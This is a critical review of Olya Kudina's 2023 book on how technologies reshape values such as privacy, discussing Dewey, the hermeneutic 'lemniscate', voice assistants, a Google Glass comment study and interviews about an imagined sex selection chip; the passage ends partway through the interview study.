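# Olya Kudina's Moral Hermeneutics and Technology (2023): claims and reception

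## The book's question and its account of values

In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), the philosopher Olya Kudina argues that technologies help to shape what people's values mean to them. She often uses privacy as an example. People judge a new camera or phone app by the idea of privacy they already hold, but in her view the encounter can change that idea. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, and Kudina uses "moral hermeneutics" for the wider process, partly shaped by technology, in which people make moral sense of things and revise their commitments.

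The book began as Kudina's doctoral dissertation, *The technological mediation of morality* (2019), which she completed at the University of Twente under Peter-Paul Verbeek and Michael Nagenborg. She now works at Delft University of Technology. Lexington Books published the monograph on 28 November 2023, and the European Research Council paid for an open-access edition through the Value Change project. The book appeared in the series Postphenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology, and it lists Don Ihde and Verbeek as the series' executive editors. Postphenomenology, a school founded by the American philosopher Ihde, studies how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. Kudina argues as a member of the school, and she spends more effort on what it should add than on persuading outsiders to join.

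### Moral mediation and the gap Kudina sees

The school's central idea is technological mediation, which holds that a device's design affects what people notice and do by making some options prominent and hiding others. On this view, a device is more than a neutral tool for purposes people already have. One of Kudina's examples is the glass office door, which leads staff to expect openness at work, reduces their privacy and gets them used to being watched.

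Verbeek extended this idea to ethics and called it moral mediation. Kudina takes from him the example of ultrasound in pregnancy. The way a fetus appears on the screen leads parents to see it as a patient, as a boy or a girl, or as someone who needs their care. The scan can also reveal possible signs of conditions such as Down syndrome, which makes parents responsible for a decision they would not have faced without it. Verbeek and Kudina hold that moral agency is spread across people and technologies together, and neither concludes that the scanner itself is a moral agent.

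Kudina accepts all of this but thinks it doesn't go quite far enough. She writes that values appear in Verbeek's account as something technology has an impact on. He did not treat them as the framework that people bring to a technology and that the technology can rework in turn. With ultrasound, Verbeek asks how the scan changes what parents see and must decide. Kudina would also ask whether it changes what they understand by being a responsible parent. She calls such a shift "value dynamism", meaning the reinterpretation of an existing value in response to a new situation, often one that a technology creates.

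Kudina's first detailed example is the contact-tracing apps of 2020. Governments mostly called the apps voluntary while appealing to solidarity, and public debate set solidarity against privacy. Apps in Iceland, Israel and Iran used precise location tracking, while most in the European Union could not store a user's whereabouts. Some people refused to install one and others welcomed it. A few switched it on when they went out and off when they reached a gathering. Kudina takes this as evidence that people had to rethink what privacy and solidarity required. She also grants, in passing, that an abstract ideal can stay the same while people interpret it in conflicting ways in practice. This concession is more significant than she suggests, because it leaves open whether the values themselves changed at all.

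### Dewey's ends-in-view

Technologies can reshape values only if values can change, which many philosophers would deny. Objectivists hold that value belongs to things themselves, regardless of what anyone likes, and Kudina gives Plato as an example. Subjectivists locate value in the mind of the person judging. Kudina also considers a rationalist middle position, which holds that things are valuable because rational beings have good reason to pursue them. She thinks this position ends up as objectivism, because something in the things themselves must explain why all reasonable people agree.

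She turns instead to the American pragmatist John Dewey. Dewey thought that objectivists cut values off from the conflicts of ordinary life, where people need them for guidance. He thought that subjectivists reduced values to reports of feeling, although wanting something does not make it worth wanting. He treated values as "ends-in-view", working aims that guide what a person does now and that the person adjusts after seeing how the action turns out.

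Dewey's illustration is a doctor examining a patient. The doctor starts with a general idea of health, but what health amounts to for this patient depends on the patient's history, present condition and circumstances. On Dewey's account, doctors built up the general idea from many particular cases. Kudina's account of values needs this two-way movement, in which a general idea guides particular judgements and is slowly formed and revised by them.

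She also chose Dewey because he treated people and their surroundings as bound up with each other, an assumption Ihde had already borrowed for postphenomenology. She thinks his view also protects her from the charge of relativism, since a value still has to work in practice. She says plainly that she wants a theory of value that fits the mediation approach and does not mean to establish which theory is right. This is a reasonable way to develop a school's ideas from within, but it gives readers who believe that justice has a fixed content little reason to change their minds, beyond the complaint that fixed values are remote from life and rarely help in a dilemma.

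### Morality, ethics and the need for a crisis

Kudina takes her definitions of morality and ethics from a 2007 paper by Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who drew on Dewey. They define morality as the norms that people accept without noticing, and say that ethics begins when somebody starts to argue about those norms. They write that "Ethics is 'hot' morality; morality is 'cold' ethics." In the 1960s, for example, a good host offered visitors a cigarette, and nobody thought of this as a moral position. It became an ethical question once people began to ask whether it was decent to hand a guest something harmful. A host who offered a cigarette today would seem rude or worse.

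Kudina also borrows a distinction between thin and thick morality from the political theorist Michael Walzer. Thin morality is the small set of general principles that people can recognise across different settings, and thick morality is those same principles in full local detail, with their qualifications and disagreements. Kudina says that people first apply the thin meaning of a value to a new technology, then thicken it as they reflect. For example, they begin with a vague shared sense that privacy matters and end with several detailed views of what is at stake. Walzer, by contrast, held that morality is thick from the start and shows its thin side only on special occasions. The two accounts are compatible if the thin idea is left over from earlier thick experience, which is how Dewey explained the doctor's general idea of health, but Kudina does not spell this out.

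Kudina argues that people can reinterpret their values without a crisis. She disagrees here with Walzer, and with Swierstra and Rip, who hold that people discover their hidden morality when something upsets it. In her view, a technology can also confirm a value or make a new moral practice possible, and people may reinterpret what they care about in the ordinary course of using it. She supports this with a passage from Dewey about how any newly encountered object can strengthen, block or redirect a habit.

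The claim is plausible, but Kudina does not hold to it consistently. At the end of the same chapter, she writes that turning morality into ethics takes some sort of moral disruption. Her main examples all involve trouble, such as a pandemic or an unwelcome camera. The glass office door would have been a better example, since staff can come to expect openness there without anyone raising concerns. The weaker claim that mild unease is enough, without a crisis, seems safe.

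### Three ways in which values change

The account of value change that Kudina takes from her Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel also starts with unease. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) gives the detailed version. They separate three things that Dewey meant by "value": an immediate reaction of liking or disliking, the judgement a person reaches after thinking a situation through, and the general idea that people carry from past cases into new ones. They keep the word "value" for the general idea, which they describe as an evaluative device that people in a society partly share. Change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong before anyone can say what. People then try out the values they have, and sometimes have to alter them.

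An example shows how the kinds of value change differ. Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and would like all four, but that conflicts with her idea of justice. On reflection, she concludes that it is just for her to take three because she is much hungrier than Bob. If that conclusion is limited to this one lunch, van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism. It becomes value adaptation if Jane and many others keep reaching similar conclusions about other goods, until the shared idea of justice shifts from equal shares to shares according to need. Value emergence, which is rarer, occurs when existing values do not help and people work out a new one, as a society with no notion of justice might after repeated quarrels over food.

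Kudina illustrates value dynamism with Amazon's Ring, a doorbell with a camera that films whoever comes within range. Companies that sell such devices tend to describe privacy as control over one's own information. This definition does little for a passer-by who is filmed. She says some owners run the camera only at certain times, change its settings or stop using it for a while, and she interprets this as owners rethinking privacy to include other people. She cites no study of Ring owners here, so the example does not test the idea.

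The right to be forgotten is a better documented example of adaptation. The early internet appealed to people partly because it promised unlimited memory, but that memory began to harm people. Van de Poel and Kudina mention a teacher who lost a job over an old Facebook photograph with alcohol bottles in it, and people who could not find work because the first search results for their name showed a crime for which they had long ago served the sentence. Requests for removal and court cases followed, and in 2014 European law recognised a right to have some such material taken down. Van de Poel and Kudina admit that the case could be classified differently. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act had allowed people to put some convictions behind them since 1974, so the value of forgetting was hardly new. In the book, Kudina herself describes a shift in priority between remembering and forgetting,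 which changes how much weight a value carries but may leave its meaning the same.

The paper's example of an emerging value is sustainability. Plato worried about the effects of farming and mining, and the term dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing German forests. Scattered local worries became a value that people invoke across the world only in the twentieth century, after pesticides had destroyed wildlife and the Chernobyl reactor had exploded. The 1987 Brundtland report made it prominent. Whether sustainability is a new value or an old one that gained wide attention depends on how one counts values, and the paper offers no clear rule for counting them.

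Kudina compares her approach with van de Poel's and with Swierstra's work on technomoral change, the joint development of technology and moral norms. Swierstra and his colleagues sort norms by how firmly they are settled. Very general principles, such as flourishing, hardly change, while answers to concrete questions, such as whether parents should have a newborn's whole genome sequenced, change constantly. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra adds that emerging technologies can unsettle the norms people need to decide whether those technologies are desirable.

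| Approach | Level | Time span | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudina: moral mediation with value dynamism | Individuals and their dealings with a technology | The present, as people meet the technology | To inform use and, to a lesser extent, design |
| Swierstra: technomoral change | Society, with individual concerns generalised | Long periods | To improve policy debate about a technology's future |
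| Van de Poel: value change | From a single inquiry to a whole society | From one case to decades | To guide responsible design |

Kudina does not consider these distinctions sharp. She sees value dynamism as the first step in the longer processes that the other two study, and her own work as a closer look at that step.

### The argument, and whether it shows a change of meaning

Kudina nowhere sets out her main argument as a list of premises, but it runs roughly as follows.

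1. Technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it, so they form part of human practices.
2. Values take their content from practices, and guide those practices in turn.
3. A new technology can alter a practice.
4. A new technology can therefore alter the content of the values at work in that practice.
5. So the values by which people judge a technology can change along with it.

Few people would dispute the third premise, and postphenomenologists have many cases to support the first. The second is Dewey's, and a convinced objectivist will reject it. But the conclusion raises a difficulty even for someone who accepts all three. Kudina concludes that a change in practice can imply a different "manifestation" of a value, and elsewhere she speaks of different manifestations of the same value. A value can manifest itself differently because its meaning has changed, or because people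 have applied a stable value to a new case. For example, health means something different for an athlete than for an eighty-year-old, but a doctor who sees both need not change her concept of health.

Work from Delft gives examples on both sides of this distinction. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, privacy once concerned a person's own space and now mainly concerns personal data, which looks like a change in what people understand by the word. The same page lists the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens as a change in how a value is specified. In that case the value, animal welfare, may well have stayed the same while the law came to require more to protect it.

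Kudina says that the idea of privacy as control over information fails in the case of the Ring doorbell, but her description fits the opposite reading equally well. On that reading, the owner feels uneasy because passers-by have no control over the recording, and has simply noticed one more person to whom the old idea applies. Kudina could answer that "control" had come to mean settings and consent forms, which a person on the pavement never sees, so people had to draw on something else, such as an interest in walking down the street unobserved. But people minded being spied on by their neighbours long before doorbells had cameras.

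The example of Jane's lunch has the same problem. Her idea of justice may have changed from equal shares to shares by need. Or she may always have thought that justice meant giving equal weight to each person's hunger, but had never eaten with someone much less hungry than herself.

Van de Poel and Kudina address part of this worry. They insist that people who use a value in a new situation always interpret the value and the situation in light of each other, rather than merely applying the value. That may be true, but it applies to every use of every value, even routine ones, so it cannot identify the occasions on which technology changed something. Their own definitions also count against the stronger claim. They define value dynamism, the phenomenon at the centre of Kudina's book, as leaving the general value unchanged, which makes it compatible with a stable value and a new case. They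 call a change in the general value adaptation. Adaptation would show that what a value generally means had changed, but their leading example of it can also be read as a change in priorities alone.

Other explanations are also possible. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2021) describes how threats to privacy make people more aware of it and more worried about it. Someone can care more about privacy without changing what they mean by it. Behaviour can also change for reasons that have little to do with meaning. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) lists new options and changes in the burden of a decision among its mechanisms. A Ring owner who finds the settings menu easy to use may do more to protect the neighbours' privacy without having rethought what privacy is.

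People may also be learning something when their values change. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, separates changes in what people value from changes in moral values themselves, and suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A change of value would then be a change of belief, which new information or experience could justify. An objectivist can accept this and say that the technology led the doorbell's owner to discover what privacy had required all along.

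Meanings can still change, and brain death is a useful contrast. Van de Poel cites the claim that mechanical ventilators, together with advances in transplantation, led doctors to introduce the concept of brain death and changed norms for treating people who are dead or nearly so. A ventilator can keep a body breathing after the brain has stopped working, and the older understanding of death did not settle how to classify such a patient, so people had to decide. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, use the ventilator in the same way and add gene editing as a challenge to the concept of health. But a concept that is challenged may never be revised. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that prompts a possible future revision.

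The argument therefore establishes less than Kudina sometimes suggests. Given Dewey's view of values, it shows that technology can change what a value means. To show that a technology has done so in a particular case, one would want evidence that people apply the new understanding where the device is absent, or judge an old case differently than they once did. A Ring owner who started objecting to a shop's security camera would be better evidence than one who only changed the doorbell's settings.

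## How people interpret technologies: appropriation and the hermeneutic lemniscate

Kudina thinks technologies can change what values mean to people through interpretation. People have to work out what a new device is and whether it has a place in their lives, and they do this partly with ideas they already hold about what is decent or private. She calls this appropriation, a term she takes from Verbeek. In *Alexa, who am I?* (Kudina, 2021), an article she reworked as the book's fifth chapter, she defines it as the aspect of interpretation by which people make a technology their own, giving it a meaning that they keep revising. Appropriation is practical when people learn by using the technology and projective when they only anticipate it.

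### Appropriation without a purchase

Sociologists were using the term "appropriation" before Kudina. Domestication studies, which began in the late 1980s, examine how households "tame" new products, and appropriation is the first of the four stages they describe. Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley placed it at the moment of sale, when an object stops being a commodity and somebody takes possession of it. By that definition, a family that has argued about smart speakers for a year but has not bought one has not yet appropriated the technology.

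Kudina drops the requirement that people buy a technology before they can appropriate it. Before a product goes on sale, people have already watched the promotional videos, heard the warnings and formed a view. Few people could get Google's camera-equipped glasses at first, but many had opinions about them. People can also form views about a device that is not yet on sale, such as the sex selection chip. One might object that they are interpreting an advertisement, not a technology. I think Kudina would accept this, since she follows Armin Grunwald in holding that visions of a technology deserve study in their own right.

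Kudina draws two further contrasts with domestication research, and *Alexa, define empowerment* (Kudina and Coeckelbergh 2021) repeats them. She studies individuals, while domestication researchers mostly study households and larger groups. She also looks for changes in moral outlook, which they come across incidentally. But she notes that some domestication researchers came to use "appropriation" more loosely and that one of them, Knut Sørensen, studied individuals too, so the gap is narrower than these contrasts suggest.

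Kudina's most puzzling remark is that appropriation, in this broad sense, "never fails". She means that deciding against a technology is also a way of making sense of it. In domestication studies, a household can fail to appropriate a gadget by never bringing it home, but Kudina counts that refusal as appropriation too. It seems that only someone who has never heard of a technology can fail to appropriate it. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a girl who kept shaking a talking toy and asking it for a story, then concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." In Kudina's sense, she appropriated the toy by interpreting it as broken.

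This is not a problem if appropriation only names a topic. But Kudina also writes that attempts to interpret a technology are inherently connected to the negotiation of people's norms and values, and this claim about people could be false. Someone can learn what a new stapler does and use it for years without reconsidering any of their values. If every response counts as appropriation, and all appropriation involves values, then no response could count against the theory. It would be more useful to make the narrower claim that some technologies lead some people to rethink a value, and research can find out which technologies and which people. An interview showing that someone's idea of privacy had not changed would then be a negative result.

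### Gadamer's circle

To explain how interpretation works, Kudina draws on the hermeneutic circle, which the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer adapted from Martin Heidegger. The idea is that people understand a whole through its parts and the parts through the whole. Someone reading a detective novel, for example, starts by assuming that the narrator is honest. When a line in chapter ten makes this doubtful, the reader sees the earlier scenes differently, and will also start the next novel a little more suspicious. Each new understanding adds to the ideas that people bring to whatever they interpret next, so the process has no natural end.

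Gadamer called these prior ideas prejudices, in the old sense of pre-judgements. He thought people could not understand anything without them. A reader who expected nothing of narrators, for example, would not notice when one lied. But he also thought some prejudices distort understanding, and he wanted people to look for those. Kudina is drawn to his refusal to separate moral ideas from other prior ideas. People's existing views about eavesdropping, for instance, affect what they take a smart speaker to be.

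Kudina objects that Gadamer's circle runs from person to world and back, leaving out the technology between them. In his account, someone listening to music is in a kind of dialogue with the artist. But someone who listens through a voice assistant must also phrase a request the device can process, say it clearly in a fairly quiet room and rely on the internet connection.

This is fair to Gadamer, who wrote mainly about texts, but less fair to hermeneutics as a whole. Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, points out that interpreters have long paid attention to the physical side of texts, and that the philologist Peter Szondi used the phrase "material hermeneutics" before the postphenomenologists did. Romele's more serious objection is that Gadamer gives interpreters too little to do, because meaning comes to them as an event and their task is to receive it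 properly. If that is right, Gadamer's account is an odd fit for Kudina, who wants to show people inventing their own uses for devices. She treats him as a philosopher of active interpretation and does not discuss the more passive reading.

### Ihde's four relations

Ihde adds technology to the account of interpretation by distinguishing four ways a device can stand between a person and the world. In an embodiment relation, people look through the device and stop noticing it, as with a pair of glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, they read information about the world from it, as with a computer display. In an alterity relation, they interact with the device itself, as with a cash machine. In a background relation, the device works unnoticed until it breaks down, as with Wi-Fi. A smart speaker can move between these relations within a minute. It stays in the background until someone speaks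 to it, and then it reads out the news.

Ihde wrote the hermeneutic relation as an arrow from the human to a technology–world pair. Kudina objects that the arrow goes only one way, so it shows that a device affects how the world appears to someone but not how that altered world then affects the person. Verbeek later added that people and their world shape each other through technology. Kudina thinks he was right but never explained how the world shapes people in return.

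Her evidence for this objection is weaker than the objection. She cites research showing that speech recognition works poorly for people who have had a stroke or oral cancer, and for people who speak English with an accent. She says the one-way relation cuts such users off from the world. But these are faults in a product, and Ihde's arrow would be just as one-directional for a device that understood everybody.

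Ihde also wrote about culture. He held that bodily perception always happens within a wider cultural perception, and he gave half of his project to how uses vary between cultures. In one of his examples, people in the New Guinea highlands made headdresses from sardine cans that Australian explorers had left there in the 1930s. Romele argues that later postphenomenologists largely ignored this half, and he even calls the project a failure for that reason. Kudina's criticism applies better to the arrow, and to the school's use of it, than to Ihde's work as a whole.

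### From a circle to a figure eight

Kudina combines the two accounts in what she calls the hermeneutic lemniscate. A lemniscate is a figure eight on its side (∞). She puts the person in the left loop, the world in the right loop and the technology where the lines cross. Her example is someone asking a voice assistant for the local news:

1. The person wants the news, has some idea of what the assistant can do, and gives a command in a form it accepts.
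2. The assistant combines the command with its settings, the user's location and its databases.
3. The world supplies a news item, which has a slant of its own.
4. The assistant delivers the item in a particular voice and manner, and this affects how the person takes it.
5. The person's understanding of the news, and of the assistant, becomes part of what they bring to the next request.

Appropriation begins with the first two steps, which take the person through the technology to the world. The remaining steps lead from the world back to the person, who is slightly different at the end. Kudina insists that this is a single movement and not two circles side by side. She says that none of the three parts is the centre, so a researcher can start with any of them. For example, a researcher could start with culture and ask why households in Asia might adopt voice assistants faster than those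 in Europe.

Kudina and Coeckelbergh report a real case that fits very well. It comes from eight interviews Kudina conducted in the United States in 2019 with voice assistant users aged 19 to 62. One of them, Gwyneth, was listening to the news on her smart speaker when she heard that a smart speaker had recorded a conversation in somebody's home. She found it very odd to realise "that that could happen to me, using the same device," and she understood her speaker differently afterwards. It is harder to say whether she also understood privacy differently, because she may only have learned that an old worry applied to something in her own house.

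### Once round the loop with a voice assistant

The book's moral example is more ambitious. An assistant with a female-sounding voice responds best to short commands and does not object to insults, so the user learns to leave out the pleasantries. Kudina suggests that in the second half of the loop, the user may get used to giving orders to a woman's voice, and children may come to treat the device as an authority. These habits may eventually change what people expect of each other. She cites many studies in support, but most cover only the first half of the loop.

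Wu and colleagues (2020) found that non-native English speakers blamed their own English when a voice assistant misheard them, and began to plan what they would say. This is good evidence that a device can change how people talk to it. Burton and Gaskin (2019) examined whether such habits carry over to other people. They found that adults became frustrated with their assistants, but that barking orders at a machine did not make them ruder to others. This is the most direct test Kudina cites of whether using a technology changes how people behave away from it, and for adults the result went against her. She reports it fairly, then turns to Burton and Gaskin's plausible but unproven suggestion that children might be more susceptible because their habits are less settled.

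The evidence on female voices has a similar gap. In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler tested assistants with sexual remarks and found that they replied playfully. When told "You are hot", Siri answered that the user probably said this to all the virtual assistants. A 2019 UNESCO report argued that such products spread gender bias and tolerance of verbal abuse. Kudina infers that they encourage an image of women as servants who can never refuse. But Fessler recorded only the assistants' replies, so her test doesn't show whether they changed how users think of women. Kudina and Coeckelbergh also cite a 1997 study of stereotyped responses to computers with voices, which is suggestive but long predates Alexa. A proper test would measure people's attitudes to women before and after they started using an assistant.

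Kudina mentions researchers who built an assistant that rebukes impolite commands, and a children's version of Amazon's speaker, piloted in 2018, that encouraged "please" and "thank you". These examples show that designers were worried about rudeness, but not that children had become ruder.

Kudina bases her claims about children's trust on a 2017 study by Druga and Williams. *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* describes how 26 children aged three to ten interacted with Alexa, Google Home, a small robot and a chatbot. According to Kudina, children were more inclined to treat the devices as human-like because they spoke and would answer endless questions, which also gave them an authority like a role model's. But a study of how children respond to a device in front of them cannot establish that they go on trusting it, or that they expect the same patience from their parents.

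More recent work complicates this picture. Dangol and colleagues watched eight children aged six to eleven play with toys that run on large language models, in two sessions in October 2025. The children often began politely, with "please" or "Can I ask you something?" One boy asked a toy whether it could play a different song, and when this failed he tried "stop" and then "go to sleep". One pair told their toy that it was under arrest. The children gave commands because the toy would not stop talking, not because it rewarded brevity. They were not especially deferential either. One boy set the toy very hard sums and cheered when it got stuck. The study is too small to offer more than a hint, but it suggests that children test a talking device at least as readily as they trust it.

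The assistants have changed as well. Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+, which runs on large language models and, according to the company, understands half-formed thoughts and colloquial expressions. By July 2026 it was available to all customers in the United States and Canada. A Consumer Reports reviewer agreed that "almost-robotic voice commands" were no longer necessary, and found that the new version could handle filler words and stuttering, which the old one could not. The clipped speech in Kudina's example therefore applies to the assistants of about 2020. The gendered persona has changed less. Users can now choose between four personality styles, including "Sassy", but Amazon still calls Alexa "she".

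The change also offers a way to test her idea. If terse assistants lowered people's expectations of conversation, those expectations should recover somewhat among people who switch to chattier ones.

### What the figure eight adds

If "technology" were marked at one point on Gadamer's circle, between the person and the world, Kudina's figure eight would differ only in that its line passes through the technology twice, on the way out and on the way back. This matters because the assistant that takes a request also delivers the answer, but marking the technology on both halves of the circle would give the same path. Kudina says Verbeek failed to explain how experience changes the person. Her explanation is that each new understanding joins the person's prior ideas, which is already Gadamer's answer and doesn't need a new shape.

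The new figure-eight shape sometimes obscures how people come to see a device, because the world can change their view without going through the device at all. A circle could show this with a direct line from world to person, which the figure eight lacks. For example, several of the people Kudina interviewed had discussed the story about the recorded conversation with their families over dinner. One interviewee's 12-year-old sister, who used an assistant for bedtime stories, was frightened to realise that someone might be listening. In the book, Kudina also imagines parents who take a speaker out of a child's bedroom after hearing about privacy problems on the news.

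The contents of the right-hand loop are also unclear. Kudina defines "world" as the sociocultural setting in which people make sense of a technology, but in her example the news item comes from the world. What people interpret differs from the culture they interpret it with, and in Gadamer's account much of that culture is already in the person, as prejudice.

Kudina claims more for the lemniscate model in her 2021 article than in the book. Some owners fit their smart speaker with a cover that feeds it white noise until they say a wake word they have chosen, and others unplug it for part of the day. In the article, Kudina credits the lemniscate with showing that people therefore need not choose between accepting the privacy risk and giving up the device. In the book, she uses the same examples without crediting the model, and the point is just as convincing.

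The figure is probably best used as a researcher's checklist for asking what the person brought to the encounter, what the device allowed, what the surrounding culture contributed and whether the person came away changed. Romele uses the ordinary hermeneutic circle in a similar way, to link the material side of a technology with its cultural meaning. He also looks beyond the individual user, and says that understanding artificial intelligence requires considering the economic system around it, which favours certain kinds of consumption and waste. Kudina's "world" can include this system, but at the end of the chapter she leaves open whether her model can extend beyond individuals to society and politics.

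Kudina also leaves open what happens when the technology learns too, a question that has become more pressing since she wrote. Amazon says that Alexa+ can remember that one family member is vegetarian and use this when suggesting recipes. The family and the assistant then adapt to each other, but Kudina has worked out only the family's side of this process.

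## The evidence: Google Glass comments and interviews about a sex selection chip

Some of Kudina's colleagues had complained that postphenomenology was "not empirical enough" and that its members drew too often on magazine articles and their own lives. Kudina carried out two studies to see whether she could observe people reinterpreting their values. She read YouTube comments about Google Glass, and she interviewed seven people about a chip that might one day let parents choose a baby's sex. Hardly anyone in either study is likely to have used the technology, so the evidence is mostly about projective appropriation.

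### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Google Glass had a camera and a small screen above the wearer's right eye. Google introduced it to a limited group of paying testers in 2013, withdrew it for redesign in 2015 and released a version for businesses in 2017. Kudina got the idea for her study from the stickers that people put over their laptop webcams. She thought that if a laptop camera could make people inventive about privacy, they should have plenty to say about a camera worn on the face.

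Google treated privacy as control of information. It automatically copied every recording to its own servers, but the wearer decided who else could see it. A 2014 etiquette guide told testers to ask people's permission before recording them and not to be "creepy or rude (aka, a 'Glasshole')". The signals to bystanders were a lit screen, a red light and the wearer's spoken commands, which data protection authorities considered inadequate. Kudina reports these signals but also writes that the first version had no way of notifying people nearby. The inconsistency matters a little because she contrasts Glass with smartphones by saying that people can see or hear when a phone is recording.

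Kudina could not easily meet people who had tried Glass, so she looked for them online. In May 2013 the technology site Mashable had posted a satirical video about how not to behave while wearing the device, with scenes on a date and in a toilet. In the spring of 2014 she collected all 2,064 comments below it by hand. She discarded spam, promotional messages, very short remarks and anything that did not concern the use of Glass, which left 96 comments, or just under 5%. She counted a shared concern as a theme only if it appeared at least ten times, but she also gave weight to single comments that fitted no pattern.

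Kudina lists eight ideas of privacy in the comments, without saying how often each occurred, and describes four in detail. One is privacy of communication. A commenter thought that wearing Glass on a date would make the other person uncomfortable, and another asked who would want to guess whether "you are really paying attention or reading a text". Kudina treats attention as one requirement of a private conversation. Another idea is what she calls "limited access to the self". Her example is somebody who did not want to be in the sauna at the gym when a Glass wearer walked in.

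Her third idea is privacy of experience and memories. One commenter suggested going dirt biking without showing it to the entire internet, and Kudina interprets this as a wish to reclaim the right to form good memories. Her last idea is privacy in public. When someone objected that anyone could now film them in the street, another replied, "Because there is an expectation of privacy out in public right?" The reply was sarcastic, but Kudina thinks people do expect privacy in public. They rely on strangers to look past them, and they can't be sure that a stranger wearing Glass is doing so.

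Google's idea of privacy fits most of these complaints poorly. Sharing settings do not help a person whose date may be reading messages, or address the complaint about the dirt biker, who has full control of the recording and, in the commenter's view, shares too much of it. The person in the sauna could refuse permission to record, but might well object to the glasses even when they were switched off. This result is useful to designers and does not depend on any theory about how values change.

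This depends on how Kudina labelled the comments. She acknowledges that commenters did not always mention privacy and that she sometimes inferred it from their concerns and the context. None of the comments she quotes for the first three ideas contains the word. The remark about dirt biking continues "Just enjoy your life", which sounds more like advice about living in the moment, and the complaints about dates could equally be about manners. The people she quotes who do use the word worry about Google, the police, CCTV or strangers with cameras, and Kudina remarks that the commenters mostly connected privacy with surveillance. They may therefore have had a fairly ordinary idea of privacy and several other objections to Glass.

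### New meanings or old ones?

Kudina concludes from the comments that what people mean by privacy changes in relation to Glass. Kudina and Verbeek make a similar claim in the abstract of *Ethics from Within* (2019), where they first published the study, saying that they examine how people "articulate new meanings of the value of privacy". In the book, Kudina is more cautious in places. She describes the study as exploratory and unrepresentative, and asks readers to treat it as a suggestive illustration.

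The comments do not show that the views of privacy they express are new. Each records what somebody thought on one occasion, and Kudina does not know what the same person thought before hearing of Glass. Her evidence is that different people said different things, but people differ about privacy anyway. She cites research by Steijn and Vedder which found that the young and the old understand it differently.

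Some of the comments seem to draw on ideas older than Glass. The person worried about the sauna recalled how irritating it was in 1990 when somebody in the grocery queue made a call on a brick-sized Motorola phone, and expected Glass to be "50x as intrusive". Kudina takes the comparison as a sign that ideas of appropriate behaviour changed with mobile phones. They surely did, but this commenter seems to have kept the same standard for over twenty years and applied it to Glass. To explain privacy in public, Kudina cites Fran Tonkiss, who described an ethics of looking past other people's faces in 2003, a decade before Glass. Kudina herself says that Glass led people to reveal unspoken understandings of privacy that they already had.

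She adds that they reviewed those understandings and contested the definition of privacy as control of information. The comments are better evidence of the contesting than of the reviewing, since someone can reject Google's definition because it never matched their own. One commenter, who apparently wore Glass, described an "evolving" etiquette and took care over when to put the device on in the conservative American South, which is some evidence of new manners but not of a new idea of privacy.

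It would have helped if Kudina had analysed comments on camera phones from before 2013 in the same way and checked whether any of her eight ideas were missing. Her analysis would now be hard to repeat in full. When she returned to the video in 2022, only 589 comments remained, perhaps because YouTube had tightened its filtering. The 96 comments she had chosen were still there that March, so other researchers could check how she interpreted them, but not how she chose them.

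### Why interviews, and why IPA

Kudina was also dissatisfied with the comments because they contained people's finished opinions but little about how they had arrived at them. She wanted to hear people think aloud, and considered two methods.

Verbeek had recommended conversation analysis, which Kudina discusses together with the related approach of discursive psychology. Practitioners record everyday talk and transcribe it in great detail, including pauses, interruptions and changes of tone. They study what speakers do to each other by talking, such as assigning blame or claiming to know best, and whether the others accept or resist it.

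Kudina chose Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis (IPA) instead. The psychologist Jonathan Smith and his colleagues developed it from the 1990s to study how people make sense of important experiences, most often illness. The researcher interviews a small group, usually no more than ten people, and transcribes the interviews word for word. She reads one transcript several times, makes notes and groups them into themes, then does the same with each of the others before looking for patterns across the group. Practitioners call this "double hermeneutics" because the researcher interprets how people interpret their own experiences.

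Kudina chose IPA mainly because it deals with what people say, whereas conversation analysis deals with how they say it. She also points out that people rarely chat about a product that is not on sale, so there would be little spontaneous talk to record. IPA also draws on Gadamer, as her own theory does. These are good reasons, but conversation analysis could still be of some use for her purposes. De Boer and colleagues, whom Kudina cites, used it in 2020 to extend mediation theory by studying how neuroscientists talk about their instruments.

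Conversation analysis would also have drawn attention to the interviewer. When a man Kudina calls Hendriks brings up liberalism, she asks him how sex selection technology relates to it. He pauses, then begins his answer with "Maybe". He may never have considered that relation until she asked. IPA allows for the researcher's influence in principle, but it is difficult to tell how much of such an answer is due to the technology and how much to the question.

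Her study also departs from usual IPA practice in its choice of participants. Participants in an IPA study normally form a fairly uniform group who share an experience, such as having the same disease. Kudina's participants had very different backgrounds, and none had any experience of the chip. She argues that the method can also cover people's perceptions and views, and that her participants could draw on their experience of being somebody's child, or of thinking about becoming a parent.

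### A chip that nobody has used

Dutch researchers were developing a small chip to analyse sperm. Sperm cells with an X chromosome, which produce girls, are slightly heavier than those with a Y, so an adapted chip could in principle separate them. Kudina stresses that the developers had no plans to use it to choose the sex of human babies, but she asked people to imagine that somebody did.

The imagined chip would differ greatly from the methods parents use now. According to the book's figures, sorting sperm in a clinic costs $1,300 to $3,400 per attempt and gives the desired sex 75% to 85% of the time. Testing embryos is about 99% reliable but requires in vitro fertilisation and costs $18,000 to $25,000. Many countries forbid both unless there is a medical reason, such as avoiding haemophilia. The chip might cost as little as a pregnancy test and work at home, although users would have to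 inseminate themselves and might need several attempts.

De Haan (2017), at the University of Twente, had already argued in *Mediation and the Morality of Sex Selection* that a technology can affect the ethical criteria people use to assess it. Kudina looked for signs of this in interviews with four men and three women aged 26 to 56. They came from four Dutch provinces and included students, a social worker and people without a job. She interviewed them in Dutch or English and gave them pseudonyms. As a Ukrainian living in the Netherlands, she felt that being partly an outsider helped her notice what they took for granted.

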